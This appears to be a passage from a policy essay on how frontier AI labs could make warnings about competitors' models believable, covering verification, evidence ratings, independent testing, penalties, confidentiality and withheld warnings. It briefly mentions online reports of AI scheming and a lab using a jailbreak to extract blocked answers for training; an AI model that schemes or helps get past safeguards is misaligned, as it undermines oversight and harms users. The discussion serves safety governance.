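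By that spring, Stenberg said junk had largely given way to a flood of reports, many of them good, that took him hours every day to handle. AI tools had improved over the same months, so it is hard to know how much of the change came from removing the reward. Frontier labs could face the same problem if each used AI agents to test every competitor's model, and somebody would have to decide which warnings to read first even if all of them were honest.

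### What would make a warning more believable

Lab A can start with evidence that Lab B already has. The 200 tasks ran on Lab B's servers, so Lab B has its own record of what the agent did, unless it has deleted it. Lab A could send its account name and the times of the 12 shutdowns, and Lab B could look them up. Lab B could also check whether Lab A ran 200 tasks or 2,000, which deals with selective disclosure. But Lab A would have to give up its anonymity and reveal how it tests competitors' models. This wouldn't work if Lab A had run a downloadable model on its own machines.

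Outsiders need a different arrangement, because publishing enough detail for anyone to reproduce the evidence would also let anyone misuse it. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) recommends publishing overall results and giving the details only to affected organisations and authorised reviewers. It adds that published prompts can spoil later tests, since it is hard to show that a developer hasn't trained its model on them.

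Labs could also rate the evidence separately from the danger. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) scores online posts about AI scheming from 0 to 9 for the strength and credibility of their evidence. A claim with no transcript, screenshot or link gets a 2, while the highest scores are for serious behaviour with unambiguous evidence. A similar scale would let Lab A write that a danger is severe but the evidence is still weak, which is hard to convey when Lab B can't tell whether Lab A is being honest. But if Lab B refused to read any warning rated below, say, 7, Lab A would hold back early findings that Lab B could have confirmed quickly.

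Independent testing helped most in the invented numbers, and it hardly deters honest reports. Its main drawback is delay, but a tester could check a 6% rate in a weekend by running about 50 fresh tasks. The tester should build its own setup, because a fault in Lab A's setup could produce the same false result again. The Michigan researchers, for example, got the reported error messages from a St. Jude device that was working properly. Lab A shouldn't choose the tester alone. The tester should also rate the severity, or the two labs may agree that a problem exists but dispute how serious it is, as AMD and CTS-Labs did.

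A track record like Project Zero's helps the recipient decide how seriously to take a warning before anyone has tested it, but a lab that rarely sends warnings will build one slowly. Suppose Lab B thinks Lab A is equally likely to be the honest lab or the exaggerating lab in the table. If Lab A's first three warnings all prove right, the odds that it is honest rise to about 28 to 1. If only one of the three proves right, which is the most likely result for an honest lab, the odds stay close to even.

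It would be better to ask a lab to state how confident it is in each warning. A lab that gives each of ten warnings a 30% chance of being right, and is right about three times, has been honest even though most of its warnings were wrong. If a lab's track record counted only whether its warnings were right or wrong, a careful lab would protect its score by reporting nothing until it was certain.

Penalties raise the cost of lying, as in Kartik's model, but they can easily punish an honest lab. If every mistaken warning drew a fine, the honest lab in the table would be fined for 51% of its warnings. Since it earns nothing from being right, it would probably stop sending them. The penalty should apply only to a lab that knew its warning was false or hid evidence against it, which is hard to prove. If a false warning brought in $20 million of business and investigators could prove deliberate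 deception in one case in four, the fine would have to exceed $80 million to deter it. Excluding a proven liar from future sharing may be more practical than a fine, especially in a small group where every member needs the others' warnings.

Another approach is to keep warnings confidential, so that a lab gains less from a false one. Muddy Waters could profit only if investors heard about its report. If Lab A has to keep its warning confidential, it can't use the warning to scare Lab B's customers. It might still hope to distract Lab B's engineers or delay a launch, but it would gain much less from that. Confidentiality also encourages honest reports, because an early mistake embarrasses nobody in public. But it makes a true warning easier for Lab B to ignore, so the warning should become public on a fixed date if an independent tester has confirmed the danger and Lab B has failed to act.

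Under US law, a private warning to a competitor carries less legal risk than a public one. Writing only to the competitor can't defame it, because defamation requires that someone else receive the statement. Federal false-advertising law likewise covers only statements made in advertising or promotion. Lab A's risk begins when it tells Labs C and D, customers or the press. Even then, a prominent competitor may have to prove that Lab A knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth.

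St. Jude's lawsuit shows how liability can also deter true reports. Its chief executive, Michael Rousseau, said the aim was to prevent further use of this route by people who profit from frightening patients, Asian Hospital & Healthcare Management (2016) reported. The defendants had strong free-speech defences, and the parties quietly settled in February 2018, according to Medtech Insight's *Abbott Issues New Cybersecurity Patch For Cardiac Devices*. By then the company had patched flaws that MedSec had found. A researcher with a true but unproven finding could reasonably conclude that reporting it would mean 17 months of litigation. The Schiff-Banks bill has a milder version of this problem, because a lab that wants the bill's protection must prove its own good faith.

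### Warnings that nobody sends

Lab A may also keep the finding to itself, since it stands to win customers if Lab B's agent fails in public. It could even use a jailbreak in Lab B's model to extract answers that the safeguards would normally block, and then train on them. Or it may stay silent without planning to gain from it, because a manager decides that the engineers who found the problem need to ship their own product.

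Fear of retaliation also discourages Lab A from giving a warning. Lab B could cut off Lab A's access, look for a breach of its terms of service, or start testing Lab A's models just as closely. Such testing would be good for the public, provided Lab B told Lab A what it found, but Lab A's executives may not see it that way. Their fear is worse if they suspect that their own agent has the same fault.

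*On closed-door AI safety research* draws on multiple accounts to argue that frontier labs keep some safety research internal. It is much less certain about the reasons and says many of them may be harmless. Legal risk probably contributes. Participants at a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested safe harbours for anyone who discloses a risk before a fix is in place, because people may otherwise have strong reasons to suppress what they know.

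Withholding true warnings also makes the remaining ones less believable. Suppose the honest lab in the table reported only half of the serious dangers instead of 90%, and raised as many false alarms as before. In 1,000 examinations, it would send 25 true warnings and 47.5 false ones, so the chance that a warning was right would fall from 49% to 34%. Lab B would not hear about 25 serious dangers, up from 5.

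None of the remedies for false reports deals with this directly, because they test, score or fine only warnings that have been sent, and some make it worse. A lab could at least require somebody to decide whether to stay silent. Its engineers would record every serious finding about a competitor's model, and a named executive would have to warn the maker within a day or write down why not. An outside auditor could read that record once a year. Lab A's executives could still choose to say nothing about the 12 shutdowns, but one of them would have to sign the refusal, knowing that Lab B's customers might later see it in court.
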